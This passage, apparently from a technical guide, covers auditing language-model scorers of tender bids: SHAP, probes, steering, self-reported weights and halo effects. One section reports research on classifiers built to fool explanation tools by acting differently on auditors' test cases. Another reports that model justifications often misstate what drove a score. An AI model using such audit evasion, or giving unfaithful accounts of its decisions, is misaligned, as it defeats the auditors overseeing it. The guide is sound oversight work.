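According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), some specialists recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose because the observational version confuses association with causation. Others object that the interventional version tests the model on combinations of features that never occur, which can produce implausibly large values. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the question. Observational values suit a biologist who wants to find genes related to a disease and doesn't care about the particular model, while interventional values suit a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. When the researchers set applicants' most important features to average values, the predicted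 risk of default fell much more if they followed the interventional ranking than if they followed the observational one.

An auditor who asks whether a scorer rewards length is in the applicant's position and should use the interventional version. For a weighted sum, this version gives the simple formula above even when the features are correlated. The objection about unrealistic combinations still matters, and the remedy, as with controlled changes, is to keep the test bids plausible.

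### Explanations that mislead

A dishonest developer can also exploit unrealistic test cases to hide how a model makes decisions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided real cases entirely by race or gender but used neither on the artificial cases that explanation software generates. When one classifier judged criminal defendants in Florida by race alone, LIME named an irrelevant feature as the most important one in every test case, and SHAP no longer ranked race first in 84% of them.

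Researchers have since found other ways to manipulate SHAP, including biasing the choice of comparison data. They have also proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025), and still use the 2020 experiment to test new explanation methods, as in *Rule of Thumb* (2026).

An agency is more likely to hide a feature's importance by accident when it prepares the data than to build a scorer that deliberately deceives its auditors. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, left a model unchanged and grouped people's ages into ranges before running SHAP. Age fell from the most important feature to the fifth for one person, and by as many as 20 places in some cases. Merging racial categories could reduce the importance SHAP gave to race almost to zero.

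The agency could easily hide the effect of length this way. If it groups lengths from 50 to 70 and represents them all by 60, bid A's SHAP value for length changes from −2.5 to 0, even though the scorer is unchanged and A still loses 2.5 points for being short. The auditor should therefore run the software on the original values and choose the comparison bids independently.

### What a model represents

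With access to internals, an auditor can look for the criteria inside the model. A language model converts a bid into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces a score. A linear probe is a regression that tries to predict something about the bid from these numbers. To probe for quality, the auditor runs bids with known quality sub-scores through the model, records the activations at one layer and fits

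predicted quality = c + a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₘhₘ

where h₁ to hₘ are the activations. If the equation also predicts quality well for new bids, the activations contain information about quality.

The coefficients a₁ to aₘ describe how the auditor can work out quality from the activations, not how the model turns quality into points, so they are not criterion weights. The faulty scorer could represent quality perfectly and still give it a weight of only 0.35. Almost any model that has processed a whole proposal contains information about its length, so a lawful scorer probably does too, and finding that information would not be evidence of a violation.

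A probe can also pick up the wrong feature. In the archive with the loose pattern, length correlates with quality at 0.6, so a "quality" probe that reads only length would still look moderately successful. The auditor should test the probe on bids in which quality and length vary independently, such as those written for the controlled changes.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can represent something without acting on it. The study examined 64 models that judge the quality of text, most of them language models that choose the better of two answers. One test used pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface, often because it is longer. The verdicts of 50 models agreed with human judgements 45.6% of the time on average, which is worse than chance. Probes on the same models' activations picked the better answer 84.6% of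 the time.

Much of that success came from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would have been right about 80% of the time. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before fitting the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, still well above the 50.7% they got with randomly shuffled answers. So the models contained information about which answer was better that those surface features didn't explain, and their verdicts often contradicted it.

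Scoring bids one at a time is more like two other tests in the study, in which models scored single answers against a rubric. In those tests, probes and other readings of the activations agreed with human scores no better than the models' own scores did. The question is still open, because each test had only 80 human scores and earlier researchers found a gain on single answers with a different method. An agency should not assume that reading its model's activations will produce better scores than the model already gives.

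### Changing the activations

To find out whether a represented feature affects the score, the auditor has to change the activations while the model runs. Steering pushes the activations in the direction that a probe or a comparison of bids has associated with the feature. Ablation removes the activations' component in that direction. Patching copies activations from the model's run on one text into its run on another.

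*Inside the Unfair Judge* used steering to study scores from 1 to 10. The researchers first added irrelevant cues to answers. A note that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 1.56 points on average. A statement that the answer had been carefully revised raised them by about 0.8 points, and bidders could easily write such a statement. The researchers then found a direction for each cue by comparing activations with and without it, and they steered along the directions for three cues. When they shifted the activations for answers without the cue in its direction, the scores fell much as they had when the cue was added. Shifting the activations for answers with the cue the opposite way largely restored their scores. Shifts of the same size in random directions had less than a tenth of the effect.

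These directions partly overlap. When the researchers used the direction for the wrong cue, the effect was about half as large as with the right one, but several times larger than with a random direction. An auditor who tries to remove length from a model might therefore also remove part of something legitimate, such as technical detail. Remeasuring the weights of all the criteria makes sense after any such change.

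When Mukherjee and Sitaram ablated length, their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, but the models agreed with people no more often than before. This may be because removing a proxy doesn't give its weight back to the criteria. In the running example, the faulty scorer without length still weights quality at 0.35, price at 0.30 and environment at 0.10, so bid A gets 49 points, bid B gets 51, and the contract still goes to the wrong firm.

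Changing the activations is also a more reliable way to find which components matter than the common shortcut of calculating each component's direct contribution to the output. In 41 models, the shortcut's ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking Mukherjee and Sitaram obtained by disabling components one at a time. The shortcut misses effects that pass through later components, and these effects made up 82% of the bias they studied.

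Even a successful intervention does not show that the model normally works that way. Pushing the activations hard in some direction may lower a score even if they hardly move in that direction when the model reads real bids. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore separate three claims: that one can decode a feature from the activations, that changing it affects the verdict, and that the model used it in reaching its own verdict. They establish the first two and leave the third open. *Inside the Unfair Judge* likewise claims only that its directions are sufficient to change scores, not that the model normally uses them.

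Patching can get closer to an answer. Suppose the auditor has two versions of a bid, with quality sub-scores of 40 and 80, and the faulty scorer gives the better version 14 more points. The auditor reruns the scorer on the worse version, replacing only the part of the activations that represents quality with the same part from the better version's run. If the total rises by 14, that part can account for the whole effect. If it rises by 5, most of the effect probably passes through other parts of the activations.

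Either way, the weight is 14 / 40 = 0.35, which the auditor already knew from scoring the two versions. The activations have no natural unit corresponding to a point of quality. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, the strength of the push ranged from about 2 to about 76, depending on the cue and the layer. To convert such a number into a criterion weight, the auditor needs to know how far a one-point improvement in quality moves the activations, and measuring that requires bids whose quality differs by a known amount.

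None of the studies cited here has recovered numerical criterion weights from a model's internals. Examining the internals can still help when controlled changes don't settle why a score changed. Suppose the total rises when the auditor adds an appendix, and the cause could be its length or its technical vocabulary. If the rise disappears when the auditor removes the model's internal direction for length, but not when the auditor removes the one for vocabulary, length is the likelier cause.

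A model's internals could also help an agency decide which scores a person should check. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a simple formula based on the activations predicted which answers would lose points because of an irrelevant cue. On three new sets of questions, it ranked an affected answer above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a language model given only the text.

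The auditor should examine the model with exactly the prompt and output format that the agency uses. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces inconsistent scores to differences in output format. According to Mukherjee and Sitaram, it found that models use a shared internal part to evaluate across formats, and that this part feeds separate, fragile branches for different formats. A finding about how a model chooses between two bids may therefore not apply when the same model scores each bid out of 100.

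### Asking the model for its weights

People can often report their own weights fairly accurately. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether language models can do the same. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. "Macbeth", for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. They gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100 and calculated which option each character would choose. They then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices per character, without including the weights in the training data.

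The researchers had each model make 5,000 new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The weights were random, so a model can't guess them from common sense. The models before this training serve as a check on that.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
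| Target weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and the original model's guesses | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights and the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also helped with new types of decision for which the models had received no weights, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

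These results are impressive because nobody had told the models the weights in words, but they are far from precise enough for an audit. If the learned weights vary as widely as the target weights, a correlation of 0.75 leaves a typical error of about 38 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Part of the correlation may also come from getting the sign of each weight right, for example by knowing that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. In a tender, everyone already knows that higher quality should raise the score, and the dispute is about how much.

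Prompted scorers have a further problem, which the experiment avoided, because their prompt contains the mandated weights. If the auditor asks such a model how much quality counts, it can repeat the 0.50 from its instructions regardless of how it scores the bids. Removing the weights from the prompt before asking doesn't help much, because the model may then score differently. Training the model to report its weights might improve the answers, but the agency would first have to measure the correct weights in other competitions to use as training data.

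Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may report their weights more accurately. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models inspected their own processing or learned to describe their preferences when they learned them.

Freedman and Toni had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software, and asked them the easier question of which of four attributes had mattered most in each choice. A formula fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted its new ones 80.4% of the time, but the model named the formula's most influential attribute only 61.0% of the time. That rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini with more reasoning on policies.

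Some of the mismatches are harmless, because either answer is reasonable when two attributes matter almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the leading attributes were closest, the model's answer differed from the formula's 42% of the time, compared with 11% where one attribute clearly led.

The formula could also be wrong, so Freedman and Toni checked it by removing information in 314 cases where the model had named a different attribute from the formula. Removing the formula's attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The named attributes did influence the choice, but usually less than the formula's did.

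In a new conversation, the same models also rated how decisive each attribute was, without being asked to choose. The highest-rated attribute matched the formula 61.3% of the time, about as often as when a model explained its choice immediately. This suggests that a model's explanation may draw more on a general idea of what matters than on any special information about how it decided.

The two studies are compatible. A model's account of its weights is better than a guess and often identifies a real influence, but it is wrong too often to rely on without measurement. Both studies check the account against weights estimated from the model's behaviour. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses SHAP values for this comparison instead, but those depend on how the data vary as well as on the weights.

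### What a written justification is worth

A justification in an award file usually names strengths and weaknesses and explains why one bid beat another, but gives no weights. In the running example, the model might write that bid B's much better price outweighs bid A's higher quality. That would be a faithful description of the faulty scorer, which gives B's lead on price 9 points and A's lead on quality only 7. But the award would be unlawful, because A's lead should have been worth 10. The explanation wouldn't reveal this error because it omits the relative weight of quality and price.

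Length doesn't appear in this justification either, and an honest model would have no reason to mention it, since both bids are equally long.

Justifications can also leave out or misidentify influences on a score. Bueno and colleagues had language models pick the ten sentences in a classroom transcript that had most influenced a rating of the teacher's feedback, then deleted those sentences and scored the transcript again. The deletions had little consistent effect, and deleting sentences chosen by SHAP typically changed the scores more. The SHAP values came from smaller models trained for this task, which might have made the comparison unfair, but the sentences chosen this way carried over well to other models too. A passage that a model quotes in support of a score may therefore have contributed very little to it.

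An agency that has a language model turn SHAP values into prose adds another step at which information can be lost. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the prompt for the language model contained only four features, which carried 72.3% of the total SHAP importance on average. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that language models did not reliably keep features in the right order of importance when explaining another model's credit decisions. Without the true order, they relied on general knowledge of what matters in lending. A letter to a losing bidder could likewise describe how tenders usually work instead of how the scorer treated that bid.

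The justification is still worth keeping for tracing, and it may also reveal a problem directly. If the file contains a comment that a proposal was "too brief" and the notice set no minimum length, a losing bidder has something to complain about, whether or not brevity lowered the score. But a file with no mention of length is not evidence that length had no effect.

Words that recur in the model's explanations across many files can suggest what to test. If the explanations nearly always describe the highest-scoring bids as "comprehensive" and the others as "limited in detail", the auditor should test length and detail separately with controlled changes.

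The auditor can also test a single justification, for example that bid A lost points because its inspection schedule was vague. The auditor replaces the schedule with a precise one of the same length and has the model score the bid again. If the total doesn't change, the stated reason was probably not the real one. If the total rises, the reason was at least partly true, but the auditor needs independent quality scores for both versions to tell whether it rose by the right amount.

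## Checking systems that score each criterion separately

An agency can spare its auditors much of the work of estimating weights by having the model give only sub-scores and ordinary code apply the weights. Auditors can then check the arithmetic by recalculating the scores, but they still have to find out whether each sub-score measures only its own criterion.

### What the code can get wrong

*Autorubric* describes open-source software built this way. It sends each criterion to the model in a separate call and applies the weights in code. The model can also answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the software then follows whichever rule the user has chosen. One option, which most of the reported experiments used, is to skip the criterion and divide by the weights that remain:

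total = sum of (weight × sub-score) over the assessed criteria / sum of their weights

This changes the weights. Suppose bid A has sub-scores of 80 for quality, 50 for price and 20 for its environmental plan. Its lawful total is 40 + 15 + 4 = 59, and it loses to bid B, which has 66. If A's plan is instead too vague for the model to assess, the code returns (40 + 15) / 0.80 = 68.75 and A wins. Counting the missing sub-score as zero would give A 55. An auditor who reruns the agency's code will get 68.75 again, so the auditor has to recalculate the total from the formula in the notice.

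Some published methods change the weights on purpose. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calculates weights from a language model's pairwise comparisons of the criteria. *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gives more weight to criteria that better separate highly rated texts from poorly rated ones. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of any judgement that changes when the question is reworded, so two answers to the same prompt can have different weights.

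These methods make sense where nobody has prescribed the weights, but an agency that used one could easily violate its own notice. If its code multiplied the mandated weights for quality and environment by a certainty of 0.5 and the weight for price by 1, then rescaled them to add up to 1, price would count for 46% instead of 30%. The auditor should look for any step between the sub-scores and the total that isn't in the notice.

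### Why the model should not do the sum

TradeoffBench, the November 2026 test by Pan and colleagues discussed earlier, gives agencies a reason to combine the criterion scores in separate code, even if the model can multiply and add. The test included 1,345 conflicts in which the rule forbade picking a winner. The six models without step-by-step reasoning picked one in 9% to 81% of these conflicts, even when given the exact result on every criterion. Models with reasoning almost never did.

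The rule was dominance, under which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The test shows that a model can have all the right inputs and an explicit rule for combining them, and still combine them in another way. Because the rule involved no numerical weights, the test doesn't measure how accurately a model computes a weighted sum such as 0.50 × 80 + 0.30 × 50 + 0.20 × 60. Reasoning models may make mistakes in combining scores very rarely, but a line of code avoids them altogether and leaves a calculation anyone can check.

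Reasoning didn't stop models from misjudging the criteria. Pan and colleagues also used 23 pairs of chatbot answers for which four human raters agreed that each answer was better on some criterion, so the same rule should have given no winner. Four reasoning models had to judge the criteria themselves before applying the rule, and they picked a winner in 36% to 86% of their valid judgements. Every one of those verdicts followed correctly from the model's own criterion judgements, which differed from the raters', so code that applied the rule to those judgements would have returned the same wrong winners.

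### How sub-scores become contaminated

The total moves by the mandated weight times the change in each sub-score. To find the effective weight of any feature, the auditor therefore adds up its effects on all the sub-scores:

effective weight = 0.50 × effect on the quality sub-score + 0.30 × effect on the price sub-score + 0.20 × effect on the environment sub-score

Each effect is how many points the sub-score changes when the feature rises by one point. In a clean system, real quality has an effect of 1 on the quality sub-score and 0 on the others.

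A halo effect occurs when a strong impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. Suppose the quality of a bid's engineering influences a model's environment sub-score, so that the sub-score is really 0.6 environment + 0.4 quality. The other two sub-scores are correct.

| Effect of one more point of | Quality | Price | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the quality sub-score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
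| On the price sub-score | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| On the environment sub-score | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Effective weight | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Mandated weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The model gives quality 0.08 more weight than the law prescribes and environment 0.08 less. Comparing bid A with a new bid C, which has a weaker technical plan and an excellent environmental one, shows the effect.

| | Quality | Price | Real environment | Recorded environment | Lawful total | Total awarded |
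|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid A | 80 | 50 | 60 | 68 | 67 | 68.6 |
| Bid C | 65 | 50 | 100 | 86 | 67.5 | 64.7 |

C should win by 0.5 points but loses by 3.9. Recalculating the total reveals no error, because 0.50 × 65 + 0.30 × 50 + 0.20 × 86 is 64.7. The ranking of the environment sub-scores also looks right, because C still beats A. The only error is the size of C's lead on environment, which is 18 points instead of 40.

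*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that language models tended to give a text similar scores across criteria even when it was objectively weaker on some of them. The tendency was clearest when models scored work such as creative writing on several dimensions.

A model can also reward one feature under several criteria. If a bidder's electric vans deserve 10 points under environment, they should add 2 points to the total. A model that also gives them 10 points under quality, as a sign of innovation, adds another 5, so the vans count for three and a half times what they should. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the less informative of two answers to a question about longer opening hours won because its single recommendation satisfied three overlapping criteria. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) requires each factual claim to appear in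 exactly one criterion, so that a model doesn't lose points twice for the same error.

Overlap sometimes comes from the notice rather than the model. If the notice mentions low-emission vehicles under both criteria, bidders were told to expect them to be counted twice. The auditor has to read the definitions before calling the overlap an error.

Information about one criterion can affect the score on another even without a general good impression. A model that is given the price when it scores quality may treat a low price as a sign of poor quality, much as the hiring model in the Malt experiment marked down developers with low rates. If each extra point on price lowers the quality sub-score by 0.1, the effective weight of price falls from 0.30 to 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Bid B's 30-point lead on price is then worth 7.5 points instead of 9. The agency can prevent this by calculating the price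 sub-score in code and removing prices from the model's input.

When the model scores all the criteria in a single call, its input also includes the sub-scores it has already written. A 90 for quality can influence the environment score that follows, so the auditor should check whether the scores change when the criteria appear in a different order.

### Scales that change the weights

A model may also use more of the scale for one criterion than for another. If its quality sub-scores move by only half a point for each point of real quality, the effective weight of quality is 0.25. This differs from a competition whose bids really are similar in quality, because quality would have little influence there even under the lawful formula.

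It is hard to predict which way a model will err. Bang and colleagues describe scores that cluster around the middle of the scale, whereas *Autorubric* reports a model whose ratings clustered towards the ends. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli tested 11 models on four sets of English essays. On two sets, every model compressed the scale, scoring weak essays relatively generously and strong ones relatively harshly. Another set showed no such pattern, and on the last the models tended to do the opposite. A correction that works for the technical plan may therefore be wrong for the environmental one.

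Even when people do the scoring, the printed scale can change what a weight means. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* analyses how three Korean undergraduates scored 30 essays, six by students and 24 by language models, on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The table shows five of the criteria.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Scores printed in the rubric | Model average minus student average |
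|---|---|---|---|
| Creative content | 10 | 0, 10 | −3.06 |
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 0, 5, 10 | +4.72 |
| Appropriate register | 5 | 0, 5 | +3.47 |
| Sufficient evidence | 5 | 1, 5 | +2.06 |
| Thesis fits the prompt | 5 | 1, 3, 5 | +1.31 |

Register, evidence and thesis are each worth up to 5 points, but an essay that drops one step loses 5 points on register, 4 on evidence and 2 on thesis. The lowest score for evidence or thesis is 1, so two essays can differ by at most 4 points on either criterion, and each has less weight in practice than register.

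The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average. Spelling and register, which make up only 15 of the 100 points, accounted for 44.7% of that gap. Nearly all the models' essays got full marks on both, while many student essays lost a whole step or more. The students did better on creative content, but a reader who found an essay somewhat creative had to choose between 0 and 10 or use a number that the rubric didn't list. The readers gave such unlisted scores 47 times out of 1,440.

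The researchers tried two other sets of weights, one giving all 16 criteria the same weight and one giving equal weight to content, organisation and expression. The student essays came last both times, so the scales and weights don't explain the whole result. But the second change reversed the order of two of the four models, which had been less than two points apart. There were only six essays per source, so the figures are better as an illustration of how a rubric works than as evidence about students and models in general.

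The same thing can happen in a tender. If the model can only answer 0, 50 or 100 for quality and picks the nearest value, bid A's 80 becomes 100 and bid B's 60 becomes 50. A's lead on quality grows from 20 points to 50, which at a weight of 0.50 adds 25 points to its lead in the total instead of 10. Two bids that deserve 30 and 70 would both get 50, so the real 40-point difference between them would not affect their totals. Code that applies the weight correctly can't fix either error. The auditor should check that every criterion's scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps small enough to separate close bids, and that the code has a fixed rule for scores that aren't on the scale.

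### Changing one criterion and watching the others

The most direct test is to make the controlled changes described earlier and record every sub-score instead of only the total. For example, the auditor improves a bid's environmental plan by 40 points, as confirmed by independent evaluators, and changes nothing else. The environment sub-score should rise by 40 and the others should stay the same. By repeating this for each criterion and each suspected proxy, the auditor fills in the table of effects one column at a time and can then calculate the effective weights from it.

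The allowed leak is smaller when the criterion that receives it has a larger weight. With a tolerance of 0.02 and no other fault, each one-point change in environment may move the quality sub-score by at most 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04 points, or 1.6 points for a 40-point edit. Each one-point change in quality may move the environment sub-score by at most 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10 points, or 4 points for the same size of edit. A small leak into a heavily weighted criterion can therefore do more harm than a larger leak into a lightly weighted one.

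The intended sub-score also has to change, and it may not. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, the models usually kept the same verdict when the researchers reversed the criterion's meaning.

For criteria that a bid either passes or fails, the auditor can use a measure from Skalnes, Price and colleagues' *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026). They had a model make the smallest edits that would make an answer pass or fail chosen criteria, then scored the edited answer on other criteria. The measure is the net number of other criteria that changed in the same direction, divided by the number that could have changed. If a bid had failed eight quality checks, and an edit to its environmental plan makes it pass two of them without failing any it had passed, the figure is 0.25.

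Skalnes and colleagues wanted a high figure, whereas the auditor wants one near zero, because they were comparing two sets of criteria meant to measure the same thing, one written by experts and one by a language model. On their 105 health questions, making an answer worse on one set usually lowered its score on the other, but making it better did not reliably raise it. An auditor who only improves bids could therefore miss a leak that appears when a bid gets worse, so the edits should go in both directions.

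### Comparing correlations with those of experts

If the agency has only a log of sub-scores, the auditor can compare the correlations among them with those among experts' sub-scores for the same bids. A high correlation alone does not show a halo effect, because good firms are often good at several things. If real quality and environment correlate at 0.5 and have equal variance, the contaminated environment sub-score in the example would correlate with quality at 0.80. Accurate expert sub-scores would correlate at 0.5, and the difference would reveal the fault.

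Experts make random errors, however, which lower the correlations between their scores. If two criteria have a true correlation of 0.5, and the experts' scores on each have a reliability of 0.8 with independent errors, those scores will show a correlation of only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A perfectly accurate model would show 0.5 and could seem to have a halo effect. Experts can also have a halo effect of their own, which would hide the model's.

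*LLM Judges as Raters* shows that comparing halo in models and people can mislead when they have scored different essays. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remains among a scorer's sub-scores after a statistical model has accounted for the quality of the essays and the severity of the scorer. The average was 0.26 for 12 language models on Portuguese essays and 0.15 for trained people on English ones, which suggested that the models were worse. He then had the models score the same English essays as the people, on the same traits, and calculated halo for all the scorers together. The models' median was lower than either human rater's, at 0.19 against 0.36 and 0.47 on one set of essays and 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59 on the other.

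He treats the question as unresolved, partly because he ran the second comparison only after seeing the first. The human figures also changed greatly with the method of calculation. For an audit, the comparison is meaningful only if the experts and the model score the same applications on the same criteria. Even then, it is better used as a reason to run controlled changes than as proof of a fault.

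### One call or several

Sunkavalli also tested scoring each criterion in a separate call, so that the model has no access to its other scores. Across six of the cheaper models, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell for five of the six. Some halo remains, presumably because every call still includes the whole essay. An agency could go further and give the model only the chapter relevant to each criterion, but the model might then miss evidence that the bidder put elsewhere.

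Separate calls don't necessarily make the sub-scores more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judge 1,021 texts from nine datasets, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with all the criteria together. They compared the verdicts with human ones. Of the 27 comparisons (three models on nine datasets), four showed a significant difference in accuracy, 16 showed that the two methods were within five points of each other, and seven were inconclusive.

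The largest differences favoured judging the criteria together. On essays by English learners, this raised the OpenAI model's accuracy by 5.9 points and the Google model's by 6.1. The other two significant differences, of 5.3 and 4.5 points, favoured separate calls but were less robust after correction for the number of comparisons.

This evidence doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's, because agreement with human scores doesn't measure halo. If the human scorers let a good overall impression influence every criterion, a model with the same habit will agree with them more often. The two methods can also be similarly accurate but give different scores. The OpenAI model changed 24% of its verdicts between the two methods, compared with about 14% when the researchers repeated the joint method on a sample. On the learner essays, joint scoring raised the same model's accuracy on syntax from 13% to 31%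 but lowered its accuracy on cohesion from 45% to 33%. An agency that switches methods may therefore change what its sub-scores measure, even if their average accuracy stays the same.

Cost is a weak argument against separate calls. They required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because most of the cost came from generating the reasoning and answers for each criterion, which the models did under both methods. For an agency that must keep its criteria separate, separate calls are the better default, provided that the auditor still tests the sub-scores.

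### Judgements that resist division

Some evaluators will object that scoring a proposal's parts separately misses what matters most about the proposal as a whole. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring with rubrics, accepts that rubrics are fundamentally unsuited to some cases. It also cites a test in which carelessly generated criteria reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%, below its accuracy with no criteria.

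The Korean study supports the objection less than it seems to, because its readers never gave an overall impression. Their total was the sum of 16 separate scores. The reliability of the three readers' average was 0.82 for that total but only 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. The high figure shows that adding up imperfect sub-scores can produce a fairly reliable total. It doesn't show whether the readers agreed on what makes an essay creative. A tender that gives such a criterion a large weight needs more evaluators or a clearer definition.

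Better evidence comes from people who scored the criteria and also made an overall choice. Pan and colleagues examined such judgements of chatbot answers, which people had scored for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In 2,707 comparisons where a person's own criterion scores favoured one answer without conflict, the overall choice contradicted those scores only 0.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced that person's scores with the average of three other people's, the figure rose to 28.8%. Most of the disagreement in these cases came from differences in how people judged the criteria, not from something the criteria left out.

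Choices were harder to predict when criteria conflicted. The researchers used up to four of each person's earlier choices to narrow down the weights that person seemed to apply. Those weights predicted the wrong winner in 16 of 106 later conflicts. Some of these errors probably occurred because so few choices reveal little about a person's weights, but some may come from judgements that no weighted sum can describe.

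A weighted sum also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. Pan and colleagues note that vetoes, strict priorities and interactions between criteria need separate rules. Such interactions occur in practice, as in the NIH scores.

Where a notice prescribes a weighted sum, however, the buyer has already decided how to combine the scores. An evaluator who adds points for an overall impression changes the weights, even if the impression is sound. If the buyer cares how well the parts of an offer fit together, it can make coherence a criterion and publish its weight. If it wants to reject dangerous designs regardless of price, it can set a minimum safety score in the notice, which code can apply as exactly as it applies the weights.

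Separate scoring also leaves plenty of room for judgement, because someone still has to read the whole technical plan and decide whether it deserves 60 or 80. The objection is much stronger where no formula decides the award, as with NIH grants and US federal contracts. A coded total could inform those awards, but treating it as the decision would replace a judgement that the rules leave to people.

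## Reaching a verdict and keeping it valid

In the running example, the scorer passes one test and fails others, and a contract has gone to the wrong firm. The auditor must decide from these results whether the agency may keep using the scorer. A favourable decision holds only while the scorer, the applicants and the notice stay as they were during the tests.

### Combining results that disagree

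The table uses the claim's tolerance of 0.02. The controlled changes use 1,696 scored applications, which gives each weight a margin of error of about 0.01.

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on past scores | Quality 0.50, price 0.30, environment 0.20 | Pass |
| Controlled change in quality | 0.35 instead of 0.50 | Fail |
| Controlled change in price | 0.30, as required | Pass |
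| Controlled change in environment | 0.10 instead of 0.20 | Fail |
| Controlled change in length | 0.25 instead of 0 | Fail |
| Bids A and B | B wins by 63.5 to 61.5, but A should win by 67 to 66 | Wrong winner |

The claim is about how changing one feature affects the total when everything else stays the same, which is what the controlled changes test. The regression's coefficient of 0.50 for quality includes points that the scorer gave for length, so the controlled result is better evidence of the coefficients than the regression is.

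This assumes that independent evaluators confirmed the edits and that the auditor tested the scorer the agency uses. The auditor can check by predicting the regression result from the controlled result. Length rises by 0.6 points for each point of quality in the archive, so the regression should return 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.50, and it does. If it had returned 0.60, the auditor would have to find out why, for example whether an older version of the model had scored some of the bids.

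The same check works for a single contract. The measured weights predict that B leads A by 0.30 × 30 − 0.35 × 20 = 2 points, which matches the gap between the recorded totals. The wrong weights explain the whole error, so there is no need to suspect that the model also misjudged A's quality.

A scorer sometimes fails the regression but passes the controlled changes. Errors in the evaluators' scores are a likely cause, since they can make a weight of 0.50 look like 0.40. But the scorer may also treat test bids differently from real ones, and the auditor should rule that out before passing the scorer.

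### "No violation found" and "compliance shown"

If the auditor had run only the regression, they could have concluded only that they found no violation. The auditor can show compliance only if every weight passes the equivalence test, including the zero weights on features such as length.

Rejecting a bad scorer takes much less work than clearing a good one. With 272 applications, the margin of error is 0.025, so the quality weight is between 0.325 and 0.375 and has clearly failed. The interval for the price weight, 0.275 to 0.325, extends slightly beyond the permitted range of 0.28 to 0.32, so the price result is inconclusive. The auditor needs the larger experiment only to settle whether the price weight passes.

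Even a full pass covers only the features the auditor varied, so the verdict should list those features, along with the kinds of bid tested, the scorer version and the tolerance.

### Correction, rejection and rescoring

An agency can correct faulty totals if it knows how to undo the fault. If a program applied the wrong weights to correct sub-scores, the agency can fix the program and recalculate every total. If a scorer halves each lawful total and adds 50, the agency can recover the lawful total by doubling the scorer's total and subtracting 100.

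The faulty scorer has no such remedy. The agency could easily subtract the points for length, but it would also have to add 0.15 times the quality sub-score and 0.10 times the environment sub-score. Independent evaluators would have to supply those sub-scores, and with them the agency could apply the lawful formula directly. The agency should stop using this scorer. Rewriting the prompt might help, but it would create a new scorer that needs its own audit.

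People should then rescore the past competitions that the fault could have changed, starting with the closest. Among the two-bid competitions used earlier to calculate the flip rate, the 29% that the faulty scorer decided by less than 5 points contain about 90% of its wrong winners, and the 54% it decided by less than 10 points contain more than 99%. The agency can identify the close competitions from the recorded totals alone.

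A single false finding by the model, such as a weakness the bid does not have, calls for rescoring that bid and searching for similar errors.

### Setting the tolerance

As bids A and B showed, errors within a tolerance of 0.02 can still erase a one-point lead. In general, if every weight may be off by up to 0.02, one bid's lead over another may be off by up to 0.02 times the sum of their absolute differences on all features.

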